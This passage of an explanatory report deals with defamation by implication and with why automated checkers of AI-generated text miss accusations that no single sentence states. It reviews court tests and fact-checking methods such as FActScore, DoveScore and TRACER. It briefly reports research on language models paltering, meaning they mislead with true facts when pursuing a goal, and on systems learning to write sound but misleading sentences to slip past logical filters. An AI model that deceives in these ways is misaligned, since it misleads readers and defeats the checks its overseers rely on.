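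Feinman (2014) adopted the same test for a New York appeal court in *Stepanov v Dow Jones & Co., Inc*. An article in the weekly Barron's described a $230 million tax fraud in Russia. Three of its 40 paragraphs connected a wire transfer to a shell company whose directors worked at a firm founded by Maxim Stepanov, a former diplomat. Stepanov said his firm had no link to that company until after the transfer. The article also described a tax official called Olga Stepanova and her husband, Vladlen Stepanov, without saying they had no connection to Maxim Stepanov.

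Feinman dismissed the claim. He wrote that the passage on Stepanov's firm, read in context, was meant to show that a bank should have found the transfer suspicious, and did not accuse the firm of fraud. Stepanov's lawyer had conceded that the name was as common in Russia as Smith is in the United States.

Virginia requires intent, but the wording does not have to show it. Hall was a federal judge applying Virginia law, and the Virginia Supreme Court later rejected his version of the test in *Pendleton v. Newsome*. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Just Because You Told The Truth Doesn’t Mean You Didn’t Slander Someone* recounts the case. A seven-year-old girl died at school after eating a peanut. Her mother said that she had warned the school about the allergy, given it a treatment plan and brought in an emergency injector, which a clinic assistant told her the school did not need. The school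 superintendent then issued a statement stressing that parents are responsible for providing information, a plan and medicine.

The officials did not say in that statement that the mother had failed to do so. The court held that the statement could still imply it, and that she could use the surrounding circumstances to prove that the officials intended the implication. Under Virginia's rule, careful wording does not protect someone who sets out to mislead. But the evidence of intent may lie in emails or testimony, which a defendant may have to spend years disclosing and disputing.

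Oregon courts ask whether the inference is reasonable or "too tenuous". Gillette applied this rule in the case of Timothy Brown, the dermatologist whose certificates a patient's lawyer had appeared to question. In a television report, the lawyer also said that a telephone directory should check whether doctors were certified in the fields they advertised. The court agreed that this implied Brown had misrepresented his credentials, even though the sentence criticised only the directory. His claim failed because the implication appeared to be true, since he was not a certified plastic surgeon. Oregon's rule is the closest to what a scorer needs because it depends on what readers would reasonably conclude, not on what the author intended.

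The Michigan Supreme Court decided *Locricchio v. Evening News Ass'n* (1991) on the issue of falsity. The Detroit News had run four articles about the two developers of the Pine Knob entertainment complex, repeating the question "Is it Mafia?" One article carried a photograph of a car with the caption "Harvey Leach's car was found with his body in the trunk." The caption omitted that the murder was five years old, but the article stated that the police had not linked it to the developers. A jury awarded one of the developers $3 million.

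The court upheld the trial judge's decision to set the award aside. The two men had to prove that the implied meaning was false, and they had not. They had received loans and other help from reputed organised-crime figures. *Nichols* had put the burden of proof on the newspaper, but the US Supreme Court changed that rule in 1986 for media reports on matters of public concern.

Chief Justice Cavanagh, who agreed with the result, drew a distinction that is useful for scoring. In *Nichols*, the published facts together implied more than they did individually, because the missing facts would have changed the story. In the Pine Knob case, he thought, any implication came only from the combined effect of damaging facts that were true. Justice Levin, dissenting, noted that one of the reporters had testified that he did not believe the developers were in the Mafia, yet the newspaper kept asking in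 its headlines whether they were. He added that phrasing an accusation as a question, such as "Is she a tramp?", does not make it less defamatory.

The tests can produce different results for the same text. The table applies each one to the Memphis item, as an illustration only.

| Test | What the plaintiff must show | The Memphis item |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (*Chapin*, *Stepanov*) | The wording suggests that the author intends or endorses the inference | Arguable. "Found her husband there" sounds like a discovery, but the rest is neutral |
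| Virginia | The publisher meant to imply it, which circumstances can prove | Doubtful. The reporter seems only to have summarised police reports |
| Oregon | The inference is reasonable and not too tenuous | Probably met |
| Michigan | The implied meaning is false | Probably met. The newspaper never claimed that there was an affair |

Mrs Nichols might therefore have lost in New York or Virginia, although the harm to her would have been the same. A scorer that discarded every implication without signs of endorsement could miss a case like hers. Scorers should instead report the implied meaning and record any signs of endorsement in a separate field, where a lawyer can use them.

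### When the author is a program

As courts have worded it, the endorsement test is a test of language, so it doesn't require an author with a mind. Feinman called it an objective test of whether "the plain language of the communication itself" suggests that someone intended or endorsed the inference. He distinguished it from actual malice, which concerns what the publisher believed. On this reading, a scorer can ask whether a generated paragraph sounds as though its author wants readers to suspect Hale, regardless of what, if anything, the model intends.

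A program can look for the features that judges discussed. A headline that keeps repeating a suspicion suggests that the writer endorses it, and so does a passage that leaves readers only one alternative to innocence. Hall's hardest example was a congressman's remark that he hoped the charity's cost reports were true, and that no one should "line their pockets". An explanation of the evidence, the person's own response or a plausible innocent reason suggests that the writer does not endorse the suspicion. These features are only clues, because a model can add a stock line such as "Hale did not respond to a request for comment" to an accusation, whether or not anyone asked her.

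One challenge to this reading of the test concerns the word "author". Hall wrote that the language must suggest what the author intends, but the earlier decision he relied on, *White v. Fraternal Order of Police*, refers to what "the defendant" intends. Reporters write on a newspaper's behalf, so the difference rarely matters there. With generated text, the defendant may be the company that built the model or the person who posted its output. Either could argue that the model's wording is not evidence of what they endorsed.

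It may also matter whether readers know that a machine wrote the text. If a page is clearly labelled as machine-written, a defendant could argue that no reasonable reader would see any intention in it. The plaintiff could answer that readers still assume the facts in a summary are related, whoever or whatever selected them.

Feinman said that the test balances reputation against the constitutional protection of substantially truthful speech, and in *Stepanov* he worked out what a passage was meant to achieve within a long piece of journalism. An AI summary, however, may put two facts together only because a search returned both. A court might decide that the summary deserves the same protection because people benefit from true information, or less protection because no editor judged that the facts belonged together.

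Virginia's rule would be harder to apply because it depends on what the defendants actually intended. The draft may contain no sign of that intent, but the instructions behind it could. If a user told a chatbot to "make people wonder about Hale without accusing her", the resulting profile might read as neutral, but the instruction would be strong evidence against the user. A scorer with access to the instructions should keep them with its report.

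### Two people with one name

*Battle v. Microsoft* resembles the mix-up over the doctor in Aachen. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the American case as a suit over AI output that merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names.

Suppose a generated profile reads, "Dana Hale is treasurer of the Millbrook food bank. In 2019 a court in Ohio convicted Dana Hale of fraud." If the sentences concern two different women, each is true, but the profile is false because anyone would assume they describe the same person. If the second sentence began "In 2019 a court convicted her", it would be directly false, because "her" can refer only to the treasurer. A scorer should give the implication and the direct statement the same gravity, because readers reach the same conclusion from both.

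*Stepanov* does not help a publisher much here. Feinman thought it unreasonable to infer from a common surname that people are related and partners in crime, but using one full name twice in consecutive sentences of a profile makes a much stronger link. The safest approach is to require a second matching detail, such as a date of birth or an employer, before attaching a damaging fact to a name in a draft. If the sources do not provide one, the scorer should treat the connection as unsupported.

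### Questions to put to a draft

A reviewer can check for these problems by asking a few questions about a draft such as this one: "Dana Hale became treasurer of the Millbrook food bank in March. By June, $40,000 had vanished from its account. Hale rarely attends board meetings." In the source documents, police say a hacker took the money, and the charity's rules require the treasurer to attend only two meetings a year.

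| Question | Answer for this draft |
|---|---|
| What would a reader conclude about Hale that no sentence states? | She took the money and is avoiding the board |
| Which facts lead to that conclusion, and does any source connect them? | Her appointment, the loss and her absences. No source connects them |
| Do all the facts concern the same person? | Yes, each source identifies her as the food bank's treasurer |
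| What relevant facts does the draft leave out? | The hacker and the rule on attendance |
| Does the conclusion survive when those facts are added? | No |
| How much does the reader have to assume? | Only that the loss is connected to the new treasurer |
| Does the wording encourage the conclusion? | Yes. "Vanished" suggests a mystery, and the remark about meetings has no other obvious purpose |
| Could the publisher prove the implied meaning? | No, and the police statement contradicts it |
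| What is the smallest change that would remove it? | Say that a hacker took the money, and delete the sentence about meetings |

Moving the sentences further apart would not be enough, because a reader could still connect the appointment to the loss. A reviewer who has no source documents cannot answer the question about missing facts and should mark the draft as unresolved. A clean result would suggest that someone had looked for the hacker and found nothing.

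## Why checking sentences one at a time misses implied harm

The Memphis newspaper item damaged Ruth Nichols through the combination of its sentences and what they left out. Many automated checkers break a text into small pieces and check each one separately. This works for explicit accusations like "Hale stole $40,000" but fails for most of the implied accusations described so far.

### Split, score, combine

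A checker of this kind first splits the draft into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one fact. It gives each claim a score, such as the probability that the claim is defamatory or a verdict on whether a source supports it, then combines the scores into a single figure for the draft.

Min and colleagues made the design popular in 2023 with FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy they applied to machine-written biographies. A language model splits a biography into atomic facts and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The FActScore is the share of facts the source supports, so a biography with 27 supported facts out of 30 gets 0.90. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

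Song's *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* presents VeriScore as an improvement on FActScore. VeriScore distinguishes claims that evidence can verify from claims that it can't. But Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) observe in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* that such tools still verify each claim independently of the others.

FActScore measures factual accuracy, not reputational harm. A sentence-level defamation classifier uses the same design but checks whether each sentence would damage someone's reputation rather than whether it is supported.

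### Four harmless sentences

Consider an invented notice about a rowing club: "Anna Doran became treasurer of the rowing club in March. In May she bought a new car. In June the club found $40,000 missing. She resigned in July." A sentence-level classifier might score it like this:

| Sentence | Illustrative score |
|---|---|
| Anna Doran became treasurer of the rowing club in March. | 0.05 |
| In May she bought a new car. | 0.08 |
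| In June the club found $40,000 missing. | 0.12 |
| She resigned in July. | 0.10 |

These scores are reasonable. People become treasurers, buy cars and resign all the time, and the sentence about the money doesn't mention Doran. The simplest way to combine the scores is to take the highest, 0.12. Another is to treat them as independent probabilities and calculate the chance that at least one sentence is defamatory:

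1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

If the program flags drafts that score 0.5 or more, the notice passes under both methods. But most readers would probably conclude that Doran stole the money, spent some of it on a car and left once the club noticed.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the notice, but only because the second formula's score rises with every sentence. A harmless text of seven sentences that score 0.05 each would also reach 0.30. Even at the original threshold, the program would flag a harmless profile of 14 such sentences while missing the notice about Doran.

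Rewriting each sentence to make sense alone doesn't help much either. *MiniCheck* assumes that a program can check a sentence without the ones before it, but acknowledges that pronouns cause trouble. The usual remedy, decontextualisation, would turn "She resigned in July" into "Anna Doran resigned as treasurer of the rowing club in July". The new sentence identifies the person but still describes an ordinary resignation.

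### The reordering argument

A better classifier would still miss the implication in the notice if it checked each sentence alone, because what sentences imply together can depend on their order. For example, if no dates are given, "Anna Doran became treasurer of the rowing club" followed by "The rowing club found $40,000 missing" suggests that she took the money. In the opposite order, the same sentences suggest that the club brought her in after the loss, perhaps to sort out the accounts.

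Call the sentences x and y, and let s(x) and s(y) be their separate scores. The program combines them with some function F. The highest score, the average, the sum and the formula above are all symmetric functions, meaning that the order of the inputs makes no difference:

F(s(x), s(y)) = F(s(y), s(x))

The two texts therefore get the same score. One accuses Doran and the other doesn't, so any threshold will misclassify one of them. The same reasoning applies to texts of any length, even if every sentence score is perfect.

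Dates weaken the effect but don't remove it. Readers of the full notice can work out the sequence of events whatever the order of the sentences. But if the sentence about the car came last, after the missing money and the resignation, it would look much more like an explanation of where the money went, even though the combined score would still be 0.31.

A designer could avoid the argument by giving some positions more weight, for instance by counting the opening sentence double. The score would then depend on the order, but the formula would still use only the sentence scores and their positions. Suppose "In June the club fined her $20 for damaging an oar" also scores 0.12. Replacing the sentence about the missing money with this one would remove the suggestion of theft but leave the total unchanged. To detect that change, the classifier has to read the surrounding text while it scores each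 sentence, which means it no longer judges the sentences separately.

### Missing facts and true facts

Suppose the club's bank had traced the $40,000 to a former treasurer who took it in January, two months before Doran's appointment. As in *Nichols*, including one omitted fact would have prevented the accusation. A program that splits the notice into separate claims would have no claim about the former treasurer to score, because the notice doesn't mention him.

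*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines omissions of this kind in news previews, the headline and picture that readers see before opening an article. The framing in misleading headlines still overlapped considerably with the framing in the full context, with an overlap ratio of about 0.56. The study interprets this as evidence that omissions rarely change the topic and instead distort what the preview implies. Adding the missing background or conditions was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. A checker that compares topics, or looks for contradictions between headline and article, could easily approve a misleading preview.

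One partial remedy is to check coverage as well as accuracy. *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, by Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues, presents ICAT, a framework that splits a text into atomic claims, verifies them, and measures how well they cover the aspects of the subject that the text should include. For the notice about Doran, the list of expected aspects might contain "who took the money", and the check would then reveal the omission. But a person or a program has to put that item on the list. A general coverage score could also treat leaving out the culprit as no more important than leaving out the name of the club's boathouse.

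Verification can also miss implied harm because every sentence in the notice may be true. A FActScore check with access to the club's records would mark all four facts as supported and return a perfect 1.00. Psychologists call the use of true statements to create a false impression paltering. *JANUS* (2026) tests how language models distort facts when pursuing a goal. It draws on research on paltering and on earlier findings that selection, emphasis and the order of arguments affect how people interpret accurate information.

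Combining the two kinds of checker can make matters worse. A program might multiply each claim's potential damage by the chance that it is false, because a true statement is usually safe to publish. For the notice, verification would reduce all four scores almost to zero, so the program would rate the text as even less harmful than before. The trial judge in the case about stolen pets made a similar mistake when he cleared the broadcast one statement at a time.

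### MontageLie

Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with a benchmark called MontageLie, named after the film technique of creating new meaning by rearranging real scenes. In the true version of their introductory example, Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. The false version describes the same three real events but puts the trip to the movies first, so the trip seems to provoke the violence and part of the blame moves to Amy.

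The benchmark contains 1,303 items based on summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, broke each summary into events in chronological order. The researchers shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story by adding them one at a time, each as the next thing to happen. Every item has four such stories at different levels of difficulty. Two people checked 200 of the stories and judged that at least 96% at each level changed the meaning and at least 98% kept the events intact.

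The difficulty depends on how scrambled the events are. The researchers count the pairs of events that appear in the wrong order and divide by the number of possible pairs. In the example, the movies now precede both the blow and the break-up, so two of the three pairs are reversed, which gives 0.67. The easiest stories have values from 0.80 to 0.90, and the hardest from 0.05 to 0.15.

An evaluator has to score the accurate summary above the false ones. The results are AUC-ROC values in per cent, so 50 is what random scores would achieve:

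| Evaluator | What it judges | Average AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Atomic facts | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 58.71 |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 64.23 |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because both use GPT-4o mini. Reading the whole text instead of isolated facts raised the result by almost 14 points. FActScore tended to give high scores to both accurate and false stories, as expected when the individual facts are true.

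Still, 64 is a poor result. GPT-4o mini scored 68.77 on the easiest stories and only 58.57 on the hardest, and a defamatory rearrangement may be subtler still. Swapping two neighbouring events in a ten-event story reverses one pair out of 45, or 0.02, which is a smaller change than those in even the hardest stories. That swap is enough to accuse Doran if the two events are her appointment and the loss of the money.

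The benchmark has other limits as a guide to defamation. Its material is all fiction in English, and a language model wrote the false versions. These mislead only by changing the order of events, not by omitting facts or confusing people who share a name. Evaluators also don't have to decide whether the false version harms anyone.

The models are also old. Current models would probably do better with whole texts, but there appears to be no published rerun on models from 2026 to show by how much. A stronger model would not help FActScore in the same way, because even a perfect fact-checker would approve every event in both versions. Every comparison would then end in a tie, and the AUC-ROC would be exactly 50. The exception is a story that states the order of events, such as "After Amy went to the movies with John, Mike hit her". A splitter could preserve that as a claim about time, and a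 good fact-checker could then reject it. The researchers' own DoveScore addresses this particular deception directly by adding a check on the order of events.

### Why stricter logic doesn't fix it

Some fact-checking systems try to be more rigorous by translating claims into formal logic. They accept a claim if it is logically sound, meaning it follows by valid steps from premises they have verified. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that sound claims can still mislead in predictable ways.

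One of their examples is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume that the fight came first and often that it caused the decision. In standard logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so the sentence is true even if John decided the week before. This is the reordering problem again, because the logical "and" is a symmetric function and ignores the order that readers rely on.

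Chan and colleagues list several other logical steps that have this effect, using an example about tariffs. Applied to Doran, three of them would work as follows:

| Verified fact | A statement that follows logically | What readers may infer |
|---|---|---|
| The former treasurer took the money | "Either the former treasurer or Doran took the money" | Doran may have taken it |
| Doran keeps honest accounts | "If the auditors are watching, Doran keeps honest accounts" | She doesn't when they aren't |
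| Doran is honest | "It is possible that Doran is honest" | She may well be dishonest |

In the first row, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, even if B is false. But people take "or" to mean that either option might be true. A system with the bank's evidence against the former treasurer could therefore certify as true a sentence that casts suspicion on Doran.

Chan and colleagues argue that automated systems could learn to write logically sound but misleading sentences to get past a logical filter. This is their reply to a critic who might say that people who spread falsehoods prefer simple assertions to complex statements with "either" and "if". Their position paper relies on examples and earlier research on human reasoning, and it doesn't measure how often real fact-checking systems make the mistake.

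The researchers propose a method called claim expansion. A language model lists the further conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim, and the system verifies those too. The claim's score is the share that the system can confirm. A defamation scorer would need to change this last step, because the worst unsupported conclusion matters more than the proportion confirmed. If the system confirmed nine of ten likely conclusions about Doran but not the tenth, that she stole $40,000, the claim would still get a reassuring score of 0.9. The researchers also warn that the model may invent conclusions that readers wouldn't draw, or show prejudice against minority groups when it guesses what readers will think.

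Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form. A program that splits the notice into four atomic claims therefore has no agreed standard for checking whether they keep everything the notice conveyed.

### Claims that fail only in combination

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in how models compare a claim with evidence. Take the claim "Doran was treasurer when the money disappeared". One document says that she became treasurer in March, and another says that the money disappeared in January. The most prominent part of the claim, that Doran was treasurer, checks out, but only the two dates together show that the claim is false.

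The researchers built claims with this structure from scientific material: clinical trial reports, tables and charts. They kept the prominent part of each claim true and placed the error in a relationship between several pieces of evidence. They then compared how often models rejected these claims and ordinary false ones, in which a single obvious element, such as a number, was wrong. The differences tended to be largest for charts:

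| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False combinations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

All eight commercial models did worse on the combinations in every kind of material, though some differences were small. GPT-5.4 dropped by only two points on tables, which is within the reported three-point sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems more careful than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it rejected almost half of the true claims about charts (first column), so part of its success may come from rejecting many claims whether or not they are true.

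In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models the relevant facts as a list of isolated observations, which is roughly what a splitter produces, but this brought no consistent improvement. Explaining how the facts fitted together helped, and stating the resulting conclusion brought the models close to a perfect score on the trial reports and tables. The models apparently had more trouble combining the facts than finding them.

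Telling a model to list the parts of a claim before judging it didn't solve this either. These instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash stricter or more lenient, depending on the rule that accompanied them. It caught more false claims only by rejecting more true ones, and a publisher could get the same result by moving the threshold.

These claims are stated outright and the evidence contradicts them, whereas the accusation against Doran appears in no sentence of the notice. The results still show that giving a model the whole text isn't enough by itself, since the model may check the most prominent point and stop. A defamation scorer might check only the date of Doran's appointment, which is correct.

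### True facts can mislead the checker

The checker itself may also draw the wrong conclusion from true facts. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, with and without a true but irrelevant hint. One question asks the home country of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife, who was Swiss. The hint correctly says that he married a German student in 1931 but omits that this was his second marriage.

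Without a hint, the models answered about 48% of the questions correctly in both languages. With the misleading hint, they chose the answer it suggested about two-thirds of the time, up from 22% or 23%. Their accuracy fell to 25% in Farsi and 23% in English, roughly what guessing among four options would achieve. With a relevant explanation instead, accuracy rose to 97%.

The researchers also tested whether the models would classify each hint as true when it was shown alone. On average, the models classified the English hints as true only 45% of the time, although all of these hints were true. The models changed their answers more often after hints they had classified as false or uncertain than after hints they had classified as true. A model's classification of an isolated sentence was therefore a poor guide to how much that sentence would influence its answers.

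The test exaggerates the danger in some respects. Many of the questions were too obscure for the models to answer unaided, the prompt presented the hint as "a piece of information", and the models could reply only with the number of an option. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are well out of date. The researchers didn't try letting the models reason step by step, though they thought it might help.

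Whether this tendency is a fault in a defamation scorer depends on the task. A model that infers theft from a new car and missing money is a useful stand-in for a reader who does the same, and Chan and colleagues recommend using models' human-like reasoning for this purpose. The same inference is harmful when the task is to determine whether Doran took the money. Running the two tasks separately is safer because it helps keep a prediction about what readers will believe from being treated as a finding about what happened.

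### What splitting does well

Splitting a sentence into separate claims helps check accusations that a text states outright, because a true part of a long sentence can cause a checker to miss a false part. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a biology example in which a claim states that a gene raises the levels of two substances, "causing" a type of nerve cell to degenerate. The evidence supports both increases but shows that the gene delays the degeneration. The checker accepted the undivided claim. After splitting, it accepted the two increases and rejected the part about degeneration. A checker could similarly miss a false accusation of fraud in the undivided sentence "Doran, who joined the club in 2019 and became treasurer in March, has a conviction for fraud."

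*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which the system did not split a complex statement, then accepted all of it because the evidence supported part of it.

Splitting also makes the result easier to explain because, as *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) stresses, people can trace each part of a model's decision to a specific claim. An editor who learns that the ninth claim in a profile has no source can quickly correct it, whereas a score of 0.7 for the whole profile would leave her to recheck every claim.

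The evidence on whether splitting text into atomic facts improves accuracy is mixed. MiniCheck's small model matched GPT-4 at checking sentences without splitting them, at one four-hundredth of the cost. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), which tests whether descriptions match pictures, found that accuracy on undivided descriptions fell from 0.774 for those with one fact to 0.637 for those with four or more. With two or more facts, judging each fact independently was worse than the other methods. With four or more, a method called self-decomposed prediction performed best.

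Some newer systems record how the claims they extract are connected. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a splitter that returns the atomic claims, a logical formula connecting them and, where relevant, a list of causal links. If it can't produce a valid split, it treats the whole claim as one unit. A list of causal links could help with the notice about Doran, but only if the splitter includes links that readers will infer, because the notice never says that her appointment had anything to do with the loss.

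A defamation scorer can split a draft into claims to find the accusations it states, and read the whole draft to find those it implies. It can then write each implied accusation as a sentence and check it like the other claims. For the notice, this would add a fifth claim, "Doran stole $40,000 from the rowing club", and a fact-checker that had approved the other four would find no source for it.

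## Methods that recover and test the implied meaning

Most research on recovering an implied claim so that a program can check it comes from political fact-checking. Politicians often say things that are accurate but misleading. The American website PolitiFact has rated thousands of claims on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire", and its articles explain what a claim leaves out, so researchers can compare a program's answers with those of professional fact-checkers.

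### Questions a claim raises without asking them

In January 2021 a Facebook post said that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had bought $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. The post didn't mention insider trading, but the timing of the alleged purchase suggested it. PolitiFact concluded that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policy, and so gave a false impression of improper trading.

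*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) uses this post to illustrate a new way of splitting up a claim. The method lists yes-or-no questions whose answers would settle whether the claim is true, including questions the claim only implies. Here, "Did Pelosi buy the stock the day before the order?" is a literal question, while the one that matters for her reputation is implied: "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?"

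The researchers hired eight people to work backwards from PolitiFact's explanations and write such questions for 1,200 claims. The resulting dataset, ClaimDecomp, contains 6,555 questions. A sample of 100 claims averaged about two literal questions and one implied question each. Only 16.5% of the implied questions concerned what the speaker was hinting at, as in the Pelosi example. Most of the others required knowledge of the subject or the background.

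A model trained on these examples reproduced 74% of the literal questions from the claim alone, but only 18% of the implied ones. When it could also read PolitiFact's explanation, the figures rose to 95% and 50%. The model, T5, dates from 2020, and current models would probably do better. The improvement from reading the explanation still matters for a scorer, because it suggests that people often need to see the evidence before they know what to ask. Chen and colleagues therefore expected a practical system to alternate between searching for background and writing questions.

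### Testing what an implied message depends on

A list of questions doesn't show which missing facts would change a reader's mind. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system called TRACER to find out. It re-examines a claim after an ordinary fact-checking program has given its verdict. One of their examples is "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had risen, so the first program rated the claim true. TRACER then works through these steps:

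1. It sorts the evidence. A classifier labels each sentence as presented, if the claim already conveys it, or hidden, if it is relevant but the claim leaves it out. The fact that electricity prices rose faster under President Bush is hidden.
2. It infers the claim's implied message, here that Obama's economic policies caused the increase.
3. It lists assumptions that the message needs. One might be that prices rose faster under Obama than before him.
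4. It negates each assumption and asks a language model whether the message becomes less likely. If prices had risen just as fast before Obama, his policies would be a poor explanation, so this assumption matters. The system drops any assumption whose negation changes nothing.
5. It retrieves the hidden sentences that support or contradict the remaining assumptions.
6. It rates the claim again in light of those sentences. TRACER changed this one from true to half-true.

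The fourth step relies on a model's judgment about an imagined situation, not on an experiment. The model outputs a single letter to indicate whether the message becomes more likely, less likely or neither.

The dataset contains 14,994 PolitiFact claims, and the researchers set aside 2,000 from 2020 to 2025 for testing. They counted PolitiFact's "mostly true" and "half true" ratings together as half-true. They then added TRACER to two existing fact-checkers. Chain-of-thought simply tells a model to reason step by step, while HiSS splits a claim into parts and checks each one. The results for half-true claims, in per cent, were:

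| Fact-checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 45.0 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Chain-of-thought with TRACER | 48.5 | 79.3 | 60.2 |
| HiSS | 53.7 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3 | 66.8 | 60.5 |

HiSS gained the most, nearly all of it from catching half-truths that it had missed without TRACER. Its precision hardly changed, and even with TRACER about 45% of the claims it labelled half-true belonged in another class. Overall accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.9%, a modest result because 1,501 of the 2,000 test claims were false and a program that always answered "false" would score 75%.

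Tang and colleagues also added the steps to HiSS one at a time. Inferring the message raised the F1 for half-truths from 44.4 to 50.9, and listing assumptions raised it to 61.2. The negation step then reduced it slightly, to 60.5, but raised the macro-F1 across all three classes from 61.7 to 65.7. Without that step, irrelevant assumptions led the system to call too many claims half-true. A defamation scorer would need the same filter, since someone who wants to defend or attack Doran could list any number of assumptions about her.

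### Checking the order of events

A draft can mislead by rearranging events as well as by omitting them. DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed alongside their MontageLie benchmark, checks for this. It separates descriptive facts, such as "the club has 80 members", from events, such as "Doran resigned". After checking each fact against the source, it puts the supported events in the order the source gives and compares that with their order in the draft. The formula is:

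DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptive facts that it supports, and α is the share of all facts that are events. O measures order and equals 1 minus the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order.

Suppose an audit shows that the rowing club lost its money the year before Doran took office, and a draft reads, "Doran became treasurer and bought a new car. $40,000 vanished from the club's account. She resigned." All four events happened, so E is 1. But the draft puts the loss after the appointment and the car, which reverses two of the six pairs of events, so O is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. The draft has no descriptive facts, so α is 1 and the DoveScore is also about 0.67.

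Adding eight accurate facts about the club's boats and members would reduce α to one-third and raise the score to about 0.89, even though the false suggestion about Doran would be just as clear. A defamation scorer should therefore report O separately, so that harmless detail does not dilute it.

On MontageLie, DoveScore achieved an average AUC-ROC of 65.25%, almost 15 points higher than FActScore with the same model. But when that model read the whole text directly, it scored only one point lower than DoveScore, and slightly higher on the hardest stories. DoveScore's main advantage may be that its two ordered lists show an editor which events are out of place.

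DoveScore would not flag the original notice about Doran. The notice says that the club *found* the money missing in June, which is true and in the right place. It never states when the money disappeared, so there is no wrong date to detect.

### When nobody has collected the evidence

TRACER took its evidence from PolitiFact articles, in which fact-checkers had already found the missing context. The researchers removed the paragraphs that announced the verdict but left the facts behind it. A publisher's scorer will rarely start with such evidence. To check the notice about Doran, for example, it may have to find the audit first.

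Two of TRACER's creators later worked on a more realistic version of the problem. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, which retrieves 20 passages from a collection of 41,952 documents and has three copies of a language model discuss them. A "Politician" builds the most persuasive case the evidence allows, and a "Scientist" looks for weak support and missing context. A "Judge" decides after each round whether to continue, and rates the claim when the discussion ends.

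With GPT-4o mini and retrieved passages, RADAR's F1 for half-true claims was 56.5, compared with 41.5 for a single-agent version. When the researchers supplied all the evidence, debate was no better than TRACER at spotting half-truths. RADAR scored 61.1, and they measured 61.5 for HiSS with TRACER. On AVeriTeC, a collection of claims with evidence from the open web, RADAR's F1 for a comparable category was only 23.8. That category also includes claims with conflicting evidence, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing.

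RADAR detects half-truths much better when it finds more evidence. In a smaller test with 150 claims, its F1 for half-truths was 41.8 with one passage, 54.8 with five and 61.5 with 20. A publisher may get worse results, because the benchmark supplied the documents and the missing fact was presumably among them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that this requirement holds even when the models can reason and search the web.

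Implied questions can improve the search for evidence. Chen and colleagues tested how well a program could pick out the relevant paragraphs of a fact-checking article. Its F1 was 36.9 with the original claim as the query, 44.7 with questions from their model, and 59.6 with questions written by people. In Doran's case, a search for "When did the rowing club lose the money?" is more likely to find the audit than a search for her name and "treasurer".

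A program can find the relevant fact and still misjudge the claim. One claim in the RADAR study was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did so in 2012, ten years before the full-scale war that readers would probably think of. When the Politician and Scientist debated the claim, the Judge rated it half-true because the implied timing was misleading. The researchers also ran the debate with an Advocate and a Critic instead. The Critic pointed out the date, but the Judge rated the claim true because it was factually accurate. A defamation scorer should ask its judge what an ordinary reader will believe, since a judge that looks only for factual errors could excuse the notice about Doran in the same way.

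Another weakness of debate is that models moderating it without special training are biased toward neutral judgments, according to *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). In defamation work, a moderator with this bias might settle on "grounds to suspect" whenever one side argued for guilt and the other for innocence. The scorer should compare its allegation levels with those of human readers to see whether this happens.

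### Comparing what readers believe before and after

*What's Left Unsaid?* offers a simpler test for misleading news previews, which doesn't require a list of assumptions. A model first describes what a reader would take from the headline and picture, then what a reader would take from the full article. If the second description substantially changes the first, for example on what happened or who was responsible, the preview is misleading.

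One example is the headline "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". Someone who sees only the preview may imagine soldiers keeping order, but according to the article, these soldiers had taken part in a failed coup.

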